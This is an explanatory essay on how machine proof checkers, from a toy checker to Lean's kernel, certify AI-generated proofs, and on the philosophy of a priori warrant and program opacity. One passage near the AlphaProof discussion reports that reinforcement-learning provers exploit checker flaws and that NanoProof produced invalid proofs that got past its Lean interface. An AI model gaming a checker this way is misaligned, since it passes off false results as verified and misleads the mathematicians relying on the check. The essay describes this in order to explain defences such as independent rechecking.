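# Transparent Proof Checkers and Opaque Proof Generators: How Machine Checking Can Certify Proofs Written by AI

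## The question and the notions it rests on

A proof checker is a computer program that decides whether a text, written in an exact formal language, is a correct proof of a particular mathematical statement. Such programs have existed since the late 1960s. For most of that time people wrote the proofs, and the work was slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls, took about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 language models took over much of the writing. That September the company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its AI had generated in 11 days. Someone reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about fifteen months to read it.

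This makes for an odd division of labour. A language model, whose route from problem to answer nobody can follow, delivers a proof that nobody can read. A much smaller program, whose workings people do understand, then goes through the proof step by step and reports no errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" in a proof that at that point existed only as 17 million lines of code. (Lean is the software in which many mathematicians now write formal proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of definitions and theorems.)

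What do people know after such a check, and what justifies that knowledge? One answer is that they know the theorem by reasoning, as people have always known theorems, although a machine did the reasoning for them. Another is that they know only that a piece of equipment gave a certain reading and that such equipment is usually right. The philosophers Duede and Davey (2024) defend the first answer in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, building on earlier work by Tyler Burge.

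### Proofs, generators and checkers

An ordinary mathematical proof is an argument that one mathematician writes for others. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician need only call the numbers 2*a* and 2*b* and point out that their sum is 2(*a* + *b*). The reader supplies the definition of "even", the distributive law, and the fact that *a* + *b* is a whole number. Research papers leave out far more, and Duede and Davey mention that mathematicians hand-wave past steps they regard as trivial.

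A formal proof leaves the reader nothing to fill in. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces the definition to David Hilbert. Roughly, a proof is a finite sequence of statements *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ. Each statement *A*ᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows by modus ponens, the rule that derives *A*ᵢ from two earlier statements *A*ⱼ and *A*ⱼ → *A*ᵢ ("if *A*ⱼ, then *A*ᵢ"). A statement is provable if some such sequence ends with it. Many systems have more rules, and some arrange the statements as a tree, but the idea is the same.

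A complete example fits in five lines. Take two axiom patterns, in which any statements may stand in for the letters:

- Pattern K: *A* → (*B* → *A*)
- Pattern S: (*A* → (*B* → *C*)) → ((*A* → *B*) → (*A* → *C*))

Here is a formal proof of *A* → *A*, "if *A*, then *A*":

1. (*A* → ((*A* → *A*) → *A*)) → ((*A* → (*A* → *A*)) → (*A* → *A*)), by pattern S, with *A* → *A* for *B* and *A* for *C*
2. *A* → ((*A* → *A*) → *A*), by pattern K, with *A* → *A* for *B*
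3. (*A* → (*A* → *A*)) → (*A* → *A*), by modus ponens from lines 2 and 1
4. *A* → (*A* → *A*), by pattern K, with *A* for *B*
5. *A* → *A*, by modus ponens from lines 4 and 3

A reader can confirm that all five lines obey the rules by matching brackets, without any insight or knowledge of what the arrow means. Finding the proof is harder, because nothing about the goal suggests starting from line 1.

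A proof generator produces a candidate proof, and a proof checker only decides whether that candidate is correct. The generator can be a person, a search program, or a neural network. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and offers the factors 83 and 97. Finding the factors took some work or luck, but anyone can multiply them to check the claim, however they were found. In the same way, a checker works on the finished proof and needs no information about where it came from, so people can pair a generator they do not understand with a checker they do.

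### Kinds of warrant

A person who guesses that 8,051 is not prime is right but does not know it. Philosophers use the word "warrant" for whatever makes a true belief knowledge rather than a lucky guess.

Warrant is a priori when its force does not rest on experience or experiment, a definition Duede and Davey adopt from Burge. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 has a priori warrant for the product. She may need her eyes to read the digits, but her ground for believing the result is the calculation, not anything she saw.

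Mathematical beliefs can also have empirical warrant. Burge's example is a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. If the genius has been right often enough, listeners have a good inductive reason to believe the next theorem too. That reason is empirical because they could learn the genius's track record only by observation. In their 2024 preprint, Duede and Davey go further and deny that such belief amounts to mathematical knowledge. Their argument does not require so strict a view, since one can credit the listeners with empirical knowledge of the theorem and still agree that they lack the kind of ground a proof would give them.

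Warrant can also be lost. Suppose the woman who multiplied 83 by 97 tries again and gets 8,151, or learns that she had a high fever the first time. She should not rely on her answer until she has sorted the matter out. Philosophers call a reason that removes warrant in this way a defeater. For Burge, Duede and Davey, whether warrant is a priori depends on what the belief rests on to begin with. A priori warrant in their sense is fallible, and empirical evidence, such as news that a computer was faulty, can defeat it.

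Entitlement, the most delicate of these notions, is warrant to rely on a source without first having evidence that the source is reliable. A mathematician deep in a long proof may wonder whether she has already established a lemma (a smaller result she needs along the way). She remembers doing so the day before and carries on. She has not tested her memory, and if she had, she would need her memory to recall the results. On Burge's view, she may trust her memory without testing it as long as nothing gives her reason to doubt it. Her next step follows from the reasoning she remembers, with no premise about how her brain works. Trusting a thermometer is different because it goes beyond mere reasoning. Much of the dispute about computer proofs is over whether trusting a checker is more like trusting memory or trusting a thermometer.

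### Certainty, a priori warrant and understanding

Certainty is how sure a person is, or has a right to be, whereas whether her warrant is a priori depends on the kind of ground she has. An empirical warrant can justify more certainty than an a priori one. A shopkeeper who adds up forty prices on paper has a priori warrant for her total. If she then puts the same prices through a till, knowing only that tills rarely go wrong, her warrant for the second total is empirical. Yet if the totals differ, she would be sensible to believe the till.

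So showing that a machine check gives a priori warrant would not show that the theorem is more certain than well-tested claims in physics. The mere possibility of a bug also does not show that the warrant is empirical, just as the possibility of a slip does not make the shopkeeper's sum on paper an experiment.

Understanding is a separate notion, a grasp of why the theorem is true. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish the logical notion of proof, something a mechanical procedure can check, from the intelligible notion, something that gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. De Toffoli and Duede argue that the two used to go together because nobody could have produced an enormously complicated formal proof without first having some of the ideas that made the theorem true. With AI, that is no longer guaranteed. Mathematicians can also gain understanding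 before they have a correct proof. The paper's example is William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces, a major insight whose early proofs were so incomplete that two critics thought the proofs might slow progress in the field.

A machine can check a proof that people do not yet understand. In November 2026, the mathematician Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a theorem about the Euler equations of fluid flow, with a proof people could read. Next was a theorem about the related Navier–Stokes equations, with a paper that was technically readable but still needed a proper write-up. The least digested was the result on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which was available only as code.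 All three came with formal proofs in Lean, so the ranking reflects how much people had understood rather than how much a machine could check.

For many mathematicians, the point of mathematics is understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, holds that answers can be useful but are not the goal. De Toffoli and Duede agree, and grant that a Lean proof at least "secures certainty". That claim needs qualifying, because a proof can be valid without anyone being certain of it. People become certain only by reading the proof or by trusting a program that has checked it. The distinction between logical and intelligible proof does not settle what kind of warrant they have for trusting the program.

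Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, does give an answer in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that have passed a check in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers in October 2026, many with Lean code, and Friedman says he does not know that their results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Few people would dispute this as a remark about understanding, but as a claim about warrant it contradicts Duede and Davey. The standard behind it comes from Descartes, who would accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. That standard also implies that a mathematician who cites a published theorem without working through its proof does not know the theorem. Someone can hold this view consistently, but their objection to Lean is then just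 one case of a general objection to relying on anything except their own reasoning.

### Duede and Davey's question

Philosophers began to argue about computer-assisted proofs after 1977, when a computer worked through the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem. Duede and Davey's main question is whether anyone, in any situation, can come to know a mathematical fact *X* a priori "purely on the basis of" a computer's output that *X* is true, and if so, in what sorts of situation.

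The word "purely" matters. Suppose a computer outputs *X* together with a correct proof, and a mathematician reads the proof and is convinced. She now knows *X* a priori, but from her own reading. The computer has done no more than a colleague who gives her written notes. Duede and Davey give a real example, in which researchers used a language model to write and improve programs that construct cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, in which no three distinct points add up to zero (counting in threes, so that 3 is the same as 0). One program produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians then checked the set themselves, so they gained a priori knowledge that a cap set of that size exists, but not purely from the computer.

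The word "purely" makes the question whether the output can be enough when nobody has gone through the proof. Without that word, the answer would be an easy yes, but it would not help with a proof too long for anyone to read.

To know *X* a priori, a person still has to understand *X*, and she may also know a great deal about the program that produced the output. Duede and Davey think she must, because whether she can know *X* a priori depends on whether she understands what the program is doing. If a language model merely asserts *X*, she has at best inductive grounds for believing it. If the model has also stored a formal proof, and a checker she understands finds no errors in it, they hold that she can know a priori that a correct proof of *X* exists, and therefore that *X* is true.

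The idea can fail if the statement the checker verifies is not the one people have in mind. In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says the first thing to ask about AI-generated Lean code is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may also change its meaning, in which case a successful check does not show that the written proof is correct.

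The checker can fail too, because people wrote it and a programming error may let it accept a proof of something false. Xena notes that Lean has had such an error.

Even if the statement is right and the checker is sound, perhaps no one will understand why the theorem is true. People would still be justified in believing it, but mathematicians would lack much of what they wanted from a proof.

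## How a proof checker works

Duede and Davey hold that a check can give someone a priori knowledge only if she understands what the checker is doing. The simplest checkers are short enough to understand completely. The five-line proof of *A* → *A* uses two axiom patterns and one rule, and a checker for proofs of that kind takes about a dozen lines of code.

### A toy checker

The program takes a goal and a numbered list of lines. Each line holds a formula and a reason, which is K, S, or "MP *i*, *j*" (modus ponens from lines *i* and *j*). The program stores a formula as a tree, which is either a single letter or an arrow with one formula on its left and another on its right. Two formulas count as the same only if their trees match letter for letter.

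```
check(proof, goal):
  for each line n, with formula F and a reason:
    if the reason is K:
      F must have the form X → (Y → X)
    if the reason is S:
      F must have the form (X → (Y → Z)) → ((X → Y) → (X → Z))
    if the reason is MP i, j:
      i and j must both be smaller than n
      line j must be exactly (line i) → F
    if a test fails, or the reason is anything else:
      reject at line n
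  if the last line is exactly the goal: accept
  otherwise: reject
```

*X*, *Y* and *Z* may be any formulas, but within a line each letter has to stand for the same formula wherever it appears. Given the proof of *p* → *p*, the program makes these comparisons:

| Line | Formula | Reason | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*p* → ((*p* → *p*) → *p*)) → ((*p* → (*p* → *p*)) → (*p* → *p*)) | S | The left side gives *X* = *p*, *Y* = *p* → *p* and *Z* = *p*. With those values the right side has to be (*p* → (*p* → *p*)) → (*p* → *p*), and it is. |
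| 2 | *p* → ((*p* → *p*) → *p*) | K | *X* = *p* and *Y* = *p* → *p*, so the formula has to end in *p*, and it does. |
| 3 | (*p* → (*p* → *p*)) → (*p* → *p*) | MP 2, 1 | The left side of line 1 is line 2, and its right side is line 3. |
| 4 | *p* → (*p* → *p*) | K | *X* = *p* and *Y* = *p*, and the formula ends in *p*. |
| 5 | *p* → *p* | MP 4, 3 | The left side of line 3 is line 4, and its right side is line 5. |

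Line 5 is the last line and matches the goal, so the program accepts the proof.

Suppose one letter is changed, so that line 4 reads *p* → (*p* → *q*), still with K as its reason. The start of the formula gives *X* = *p*, so the formula has to end in *p*. It ends in *q*, so the program rejects the proof at line 4, even though the conclusion is true and the first three lines are correct.

Even the tests that look like bookkeeping matter. If the programmer forgets to require that *i* and *j* be smaller than *n*, the program will accept a "proof" of any statement *q*. To construct one, we replace *p* with *q* in the same proof, so that line 5 reads *q* → *q*, and add *q* as line 6, with the reason MP 6, 5. The faulty program accepts line 6 because line 5 is exactly (line 6) → *q*.

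With the test in place, a short argument shows that every formula the program accepts is true, whatever *p* and *q* stand for. An "if … then" formula is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. *X* → (*Y* → *X*) could therefore be false only if *X* were true and *Y* → *X* were false, but *Y* → *X* is false only when *X* is false. Pattern S could be false only if *X* → (*Y* → *Z*), *X* → *Y* and *X* were all true and *Z* were false, but the first three together make *Z* true. Modus ponens never leads from true formulas to a false one. So each line is true if the lines before it are, which means every line is true.

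Not every true formula can be proved this way. Peirce's law, ((*p* → *q*) → *p*) → *p*, is true whatever *p* and *q* stand for, yet no list built from K, S and modus ponens ends with it. A rejection therefore shows only that a particular list is not a proof, and is no evidence that the statement is false.

### Why checking is easier than finding

The toy checker always finishes. It compares each line with a pattern or with two earlier lines, so a proof with ten times as many lines of the same size takes about ten times as long to check.

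Searching for a proof, unlike checking one, is not guaranteed to finish. One crude method is to generate every possible list of lines in order of length and run the checker on each. This finds a proof if one exists, but otherwise it never stops. An observer cannot tell whether the search will eventually succeed, however long it has run.

A procedure can always determine whether a formula of the toy system is provable. For logic that includes "for every" and "there is", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. In modern terms, Turing's argument uses the fact that for any computer program, one can write a formula that is provable exactly when the program eventually stops. A procedure that decided provability would therefore also decide which programs stop, and no procedure can do that. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*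 (2026) describes this result as the defeat of the strongest form of a long-held dream of a "proof machine", and as the birth of the theory of computation.

It follows that nobody can calculate, from the length of a statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a limit, the crude search could stop after trying every list up to that length, and it would decide provability after all. So some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. Checking a longer proof takes more time and memory but no more ingenuity.

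### Keeping the trusted part small

The idea of checking proofs mechanically is older than the computer. Nicolaas de Bruijn's *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* traces it to Leibniz and Boole, who lacked the means to take it very far. In 1967, in Eindhoven, de Bruijn began to design Automath, a language for writing out mathematics in full detail, together with a program that checked the result. By 1976 L. S. van Benthem Jutting had translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Foundations of Analysis* into Automath and had the program check it.

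Few people want to write mathematics in such detail, so later systems added shorter notation, search and automatic simplification. These features require more code, which means more mistakes. The lecture slides *Metamath and Metamath Zero 2* point out that writing proofs and checking them place different demands on software. A good program for writing proofs is big and complex, while a good checker is small. Designers therefore had to find a way to help the writer without adding to the code that the reader must trust.

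One solution is to have the large program write out the finished proof in full, so that a small, separate program can check it. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk named this requirement the de Bruijn criterion, after de Bruijn. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes their definition, which says that a system meets the criterion if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". Paulson distinguishes the proof document, the script a person writes, from the proof object, the low-level construction that uses only the rules of the logic. The small program checks only the object. Someone who distrusts both the people who supplied the proof and their software can write her own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic.

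Proof objects take up memory, however, which was scarce in 1972. That year Robin Milner developed a proof-checking program at Stanford called LCF, for "Logic for Computable Functions". Paulson recalls that the laboratory's computer could address little more than one megabyte, which dozens of researchers shared, and that proofs soon filled it. For the next version, in Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for later ones.

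If the system keeps no record of the proof, something else has to ensure that there was one. Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which a programmer can create a type of data and restrict how other code makes items of that type. In LCF, "theorem" is such a type. For the toy logic, the protected code would contain just three functions:

- K(*X*, *Y*) returns the theorem *X* → (*Y* → *X*).
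- S(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) returns the corresponding instance of pattern S.
- MP(*a*, *b*) takes two theorems. If *b* has the form *a* → *F*, it returns the theorem *F*, and otherwise it reports an error.

The five-line proof then becomes a single expression:

```
MP(K(p, p), MP(K(p, p → p), S(p, p → p, p)))
```

Evaluating this expression produces the theorem *p* → *p*. If K(*p*, *q*) replaces K(*p*, *p*), the outer MP reports an error and produces no theorem. A programmer can write any search program on top of these functions, but it can produce theorems only by calling them. The drawback, as Paulson says, is that a sceptic has no proof to check independently and has to trust the protected code.

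The proof assistants HOL and Isabelle descend from LCF, while Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) store proof objects. People still argue over which design is safer. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, considers stored proofs a useless burden.

### Proofs as terms in Lean

In Lean, every expression, or "term", has a type. The number 3 has the type Nat, for natural number, and a function that doubles natural numbers has the type Nat → Nat. Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is a term of that type. A small trusted kernel checks the proofs. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, gives the same account.

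The idea is easiest to see with "if … then". A proof of *p* → *q* is a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*, so modus ponens simply applies that function to a proof of *p*. A proof of *p* → *p* has to turn a proof of *p* into a proof of *p*, and the function that returns its input unchanged does so:

```
theorem self (p : Prop) : p → p := fun h => h
```

The part between the second colon and the sign `:=` is the statement. The proof comes after it and means "given *h*, return *h*". To check the proof, Lean assumes that *h* has type *p* and infers that the function, which returns *h*, has type *p* → *p*. This matches the statement. Lean also doesn't need axiom K, because `fun a b => a`, which takes a proof of *A* and a proof of *B* and returns the proof of *A*, already has the type *A* → (*B* → *A*).

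A proof of a "there is" statement is a pair, made up of an example and a proof that the example works. The following case is adapted from the slides of Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*:

```
def isOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = 2 * k + 1

example : isOdd 3 := ⟨1, rfl⟩
```

By definition, *m* is odd if there is a *k* such that *m* = 2*k* + 1. The proof that 3 is odd consists of *k* = 1 and `rfl`, the standard proof that a thing equals itself. Lean computes 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3, and accepts the proof. With *k* = 2, `rfl` would have to prove that 3 equals 5, so Lean would reject the proof.

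Lean's logic is a form of type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions. Hales reassures mathematicians trained in set theory that little changes for them. He cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that showed how to translate the usual axioms of set theory into this type theory, and a version of the type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. So when Lean accepts a proof, the theorem rests on about the same kind of assumptions as those of ordinary mathematics, though somewhat stronger.

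### The kernel and the elaborator

People rarely write long terms by hand. They write source code that leaves out whatever the software can work out, and they use commands called tactics, such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". Lean's elaborator turns this source code into complete terms. *microlean macrolean* describes a cut-down version of Lean, built by students at MIT, that translates readable proofs into terms without variable names.

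The kernel receives the finished term and the statement. It works out the term's type, starting from the smallest parts, and checks whether it matches the statement, doing calculations such as 2 × 1 + 1 along the way. It also checks each new definition before later proofs can use it.

Variables make this harder than the toy checker's task. For example, it is true that for every number *x* there is a number *y* different from *x*. The rules allow a proof to replace *x* by any number, but if a program replaces *x* by *y*, the result is "there is a number *y* different from *y*", which is false. The usual remedy also comes from de Bruijn. The program stores each variable as a count of the "for every" and "there is" phrases between the variable and the phrase that introduced it. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, part of the documentation of a teaching system for arithmetic,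 warns that this does not remove the danger by itself, because the program still has to adjust the counts correctly whenever it moves a formula.

A mistake in the elaborator, on the other hand, should not let a false theorem through. If a bug in a tactic produces a term of the wrong type, the kernel will reject it. The elaborator normally reports errors itself, as when someone offers 2 to show that 3 is odd, and the kernel catches the errors that the elaborator misses or introduces. So nobody has to trust the elaborator, or a language model that writes source code for it.

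In 2026, Peano Lab's developers audited a sibling program, Lambda Lab, and found four defects that together let it announce a finished proof of Peirce's law where its rules allowed none. Lambda Lab had treated its tactics' report of success as final. In Peano Lab, every finished proof must pass a separate 234-line checker, which checks it against the goal the user originally entered. The tests include a forged state in which no goals remain and the supposed theorem is 0 = 1.

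The elaborator does matter in one respect, because it also translates the statement. The kernel checks the translated statement, which may not mean what a reader of the source code thinks it means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that Lean cannot establish whether a statement is the intended one. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code written to deceive, and recommends checking them with a stricter tool called comparator.

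The amount of code left to trust depends on the checker. According to Carneiro, who wrote one of the independent checkers, Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel than Rocq's, built on simpler basic notions, partly because people kept finding soundness bugs in Rocq. Even so, van Doorn (2025) guessed in an online discussion that Lean's own kernel had about 20,000 lines, and added that he did not think anyone had tried to make it as small as possible. The independent checkers are smaller. De Moura's post *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026) puts one of them, nanoda, at under 5,000 lines, which a patient programmer can read. Mathlib, by comparison, has about 2.5 million lines.

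Many people have written checkers for Lean. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them, listed 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, Fortran and COBOL. The site runs each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Eleven entries, including Lean's official kernel, gave the right answer every time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck all of Mathlib, and the fastest entry takes about one minute.

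The Arena's timings also show that a real kernel's work depends on more than the length of the proof. A short term can require a long calculation, for example when a proof that two huge sums are equal relies on the kernel to compute both. The official kernel takes 0.4 seconds to check one test file of 3.6 megabytes and 14 seconds to check another that is about thirty times smaller. The fastest entry checks the smaller file more than 11,000 times as quickly, so much of the delay comes from how the official kernel does the calculation. On two other small files, the official kernel runs out of time before it accepts or rejects the proof. These timeouts are inconvenient but don't threaten soundness, since a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it.

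### Joining a generator to a checker

A rejection can help a proof generator improve its next attempt. Suppose a language model must prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd. Given *n* = 2*k* + 1, it must supply a number *m* such that *n*² = 2*m* + 1. It first tries *m* = 2*k*² + *k*. Lean cannot prove that 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 equals 4*k*² + 2*k* + 1, so it returns an error message that shows the equation still to be proved. This message is added to the model's input, and the model tries *m* = 2*k*² + 2*k*. The two sides are now equal, and the kernel accepts the finished term. *VALG* (2026) describes COPRA, an early system of this kind. In COPRA, an ordinary language model proposes steps, receives Lean's errors along with relevant lemmas, and backtracks when it gets stuck.

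Some systems write a whole proof before submitting it to the checker. Others submit one tactic at a time, and Lean returns either an error or the remaining goals. Kripner and Straka (2026) point out in *NanoProof* that a generator without this step-by-step feedback has to infer how each tactic changed the goals as well as decide what to try next.

The checker's verdict can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The checker can judge formal proofs automatically, millions of times if necessary, whereas mathematics in ordinary prose needs a person or another system to judge each attempt, and that judge may be wrong.

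AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. DeepMind described it in 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that people had written too few formal proofs to train on, so the team adapted a Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this produced 80 million formal statements, or about eighty for each problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements by searching over possible steps in Lean. Each proof that passed the check was used to train the language model, which could then solve harder problems.

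A mistranslated problem was still useful for training AlphaProof, because it was a mathematical statement that the system could try to prove or disprove, and it could learn from a correct proof. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024, where the meaning of each problem had to be preserved, people translated the problems by hand.

DeepMind has not released AlphaProof's code, but Kripner and Straka built an open system, NanoProof, that closely follows its search. The search grows a tree from the theorem. At each point the language model suggests tactics, Lean runs them, and the system discards those that fail. A tactic may split a goal into several. Induction, for instance, leaves one goal for the starting case and one for the step from each number to the next. To prove a goal, the search needs only one tactic that works, but it must then prove every goal that tactic leaves.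 The model also estimates how much work remains on each branch, which helps decide where to search next. When no goals are left, the reward is −*d*, where *d* is the depth of the finished tree, so training favours short proofs and those that split a problem into parts rather than follow one long chain of steps.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, though some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof kept training during the contest, generating variations on each problem and learning from its proofs of those until it could solve the original. The reliability of its proofs depends on the axioms, the translation of the problem,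 and the kernel, which can have bugs, so *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* goes too far when it rates the proofs as reliable as the axioms themselves.

Progress since then has been fast. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in Lean, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Seed-Prover solves 99.6% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a standard benchmark drawn from olympiads and university courses. NanoProof, which used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, solves about half of them.

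Many newer systems no longer depend on a specially built search. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), Numina-Lean-Agent is a general coding agent that can run Lean and look up theorems. Kripner and Straka say it is an open question whether small models with a good search could match large general ones given equal computing power.

The same loop now produces research results. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 1 August 2026, all with Lean proofs. But a checker does not test whether a result is new. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro had found proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle put those proofs into Lean. One of the problems turned out to have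 appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

If the checker is sound, a proof it accepts is correct no matter how many attempts failed first. Experiments are different, since reporting the one good result from a thousand repetitions shows very little. If the checker has a flaw, however, every attempt is another chance to hit it, and training then rewards the system for doing so. Tao, quoted in de Moura's slides, warns that reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors". Kripner and Straka found invalid proofs that had got past the program connecting their system to Lean. They wrote a correction, and they now export every proof that NanoProof finds as standalone Lean code and check it again.

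## What makes a program transparent or opaque

The toy checker and a large language model are both computer programs, but they differ in what people can understand about them. The model is opaque even to an engineer who can print every number in it and replay every calculation it makes. Philosophers have several ways of describing this difference.

### Opacity and kinds of transparency

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gives a widely used definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". A program may therefore be opaque to its users but not to its author. If human nature makes it impossible for a person ever to know all these elements, the process is essentially opaque to her. Humphreys also allows for disagreement about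 which elements are relevant. For example, one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count.

Some versions of the definition add a time limit. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, calls a process opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot follow the steps in time. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks speed doesn't matter. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a programmer can examine the code and the logs afterwards. On Creel's account, programs are opaque because of their size and complexity.

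Creel distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, of the code and of the run. Knowing the algorithm, which Creel calls functional transparency and Duede and Davey call algorithmic transparency, means knowing the rules that lead from input to output. In the toy checker, the rules are that each line must fit pattern K, pattern S or modus ponens. Knowing the code, which Creel calls structural transparency, means understanding how the program as written carries out those rules. A programmer lacks it if she knows what the toy checker is supposed to do but doesn't notice that the code is missing the test that *i* and *j* be smaller than *n*. Knowing the run means knowing what happened on a particular machine with particular data. Creel's example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the data in a way that nobody could discover by reading the code.

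Duede and Davey call a program mathematically transparent to its users if they understand exactly what mathematical work it is doing. At any moment they could, in principle, say which step the computer had reached and how it was carrying it out. This requires Creel's transparency of the algorithm and of the code, but not of the run. Users who understand the algorithm and the code may trust a run they have not inspected, unless they have reason to think something went wrong.

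### Checking cases by a known method

Duede and Davey's model of a transparent program is the one Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needed five. Appel and Haken showed that any such map would have to contain one of 1,834 arrangements of countries, and their program checked that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map. This description follows Duede's *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*. It is more exact than the one in Duede and Davey's joint paper, where the program simply checks that 1,834 maps are four-colourable.

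A country with only three neighbours is an easy example. If we shrink it to a point, four colours are enough for the remaining map, because we assumed the original was the smallest map that needed five. The three neighbours use at most three of the four colours, so one is left for the missing country when we put it back. The original map therefore needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption. The program handles larger arrangements with many more colourings, but Appel and Haken knew the method and could have said at any point which case the computer was working on and what it was doing.

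But they could not have gone through the whole calculation, which took over a month of computer time, so it looks opaque to everyone by Humphreys's definition. Creel also uses computer-aided proof as an example of the gap between what is possible in principle and in practice. Someone could print out all the cases and check them line by line, but for a long enough program this would take more than a lifetime. Humphreys calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to think that people could in principle work out without computers whatever a simulation computes.

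Duede and Davey's "in principle" can be read more modestly to mean that, for any step someone picks, a person who understands the program can say what the computer is doing there and why it is legitimate. A programmer can do this in practice by stopping the program at that step, and no one has to go through all the steps. Whether this is enough depends on the program. In the toy checker, each accepted line is true if the earlier lines are, so the same short argument covers a proof of five lines and one of five billion. There is no such argument for a climate model, and Creel notes that someone can understand each part of a complex program and still not know how the parts interact to produce the result.

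### Why a trained network is opaque

People understand the procedure for training a neural network. They run the network on examples, measure the error, calculate how a small change in each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) would affect that error, and change the weights to reduce it. They repeat these steps many times. Duede and Davey point out that students often write such a procedure themselves in a first course on machine learning. People can also inspect the finished weights.

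A reader can tell what a very small neural network does, and why, by looking at its weights and thresholds. A perceptron, one of the earliest designs, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and returns 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with both weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 1.5. It returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5, it computes "or".

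A person can calculate how each neuron in a network of thousands responds to a given image. But as Creel says, these calculations don't explain why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. The person knows the algorithm that produced the network, but not the one the network now follows.

A trained neural network multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function, and repeats. This description cannot explain why the network's answers should be right, because it is equally true of a network of the same design with random weights, which gets nearly everything wrong. Describing the toy checker in terms of voltages would be useless for the same reason. A program is mathematically transparent only if its users have a description that connects its steps with the truth of its output.

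### A network that classifies graphs

Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who uses a network to tackle the four-colour theorem. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. It is four-colourable if one can colour the points with four colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. (A map becomes a graph if each country is a point and lines join neighbours.) The mathematician trains the network on some graphs that she knows are four-colourable and some that she knows are not. It makes no mistakes when she tests it on new graphs. She then runs it on Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases, and it classifies them all as four-colourable.

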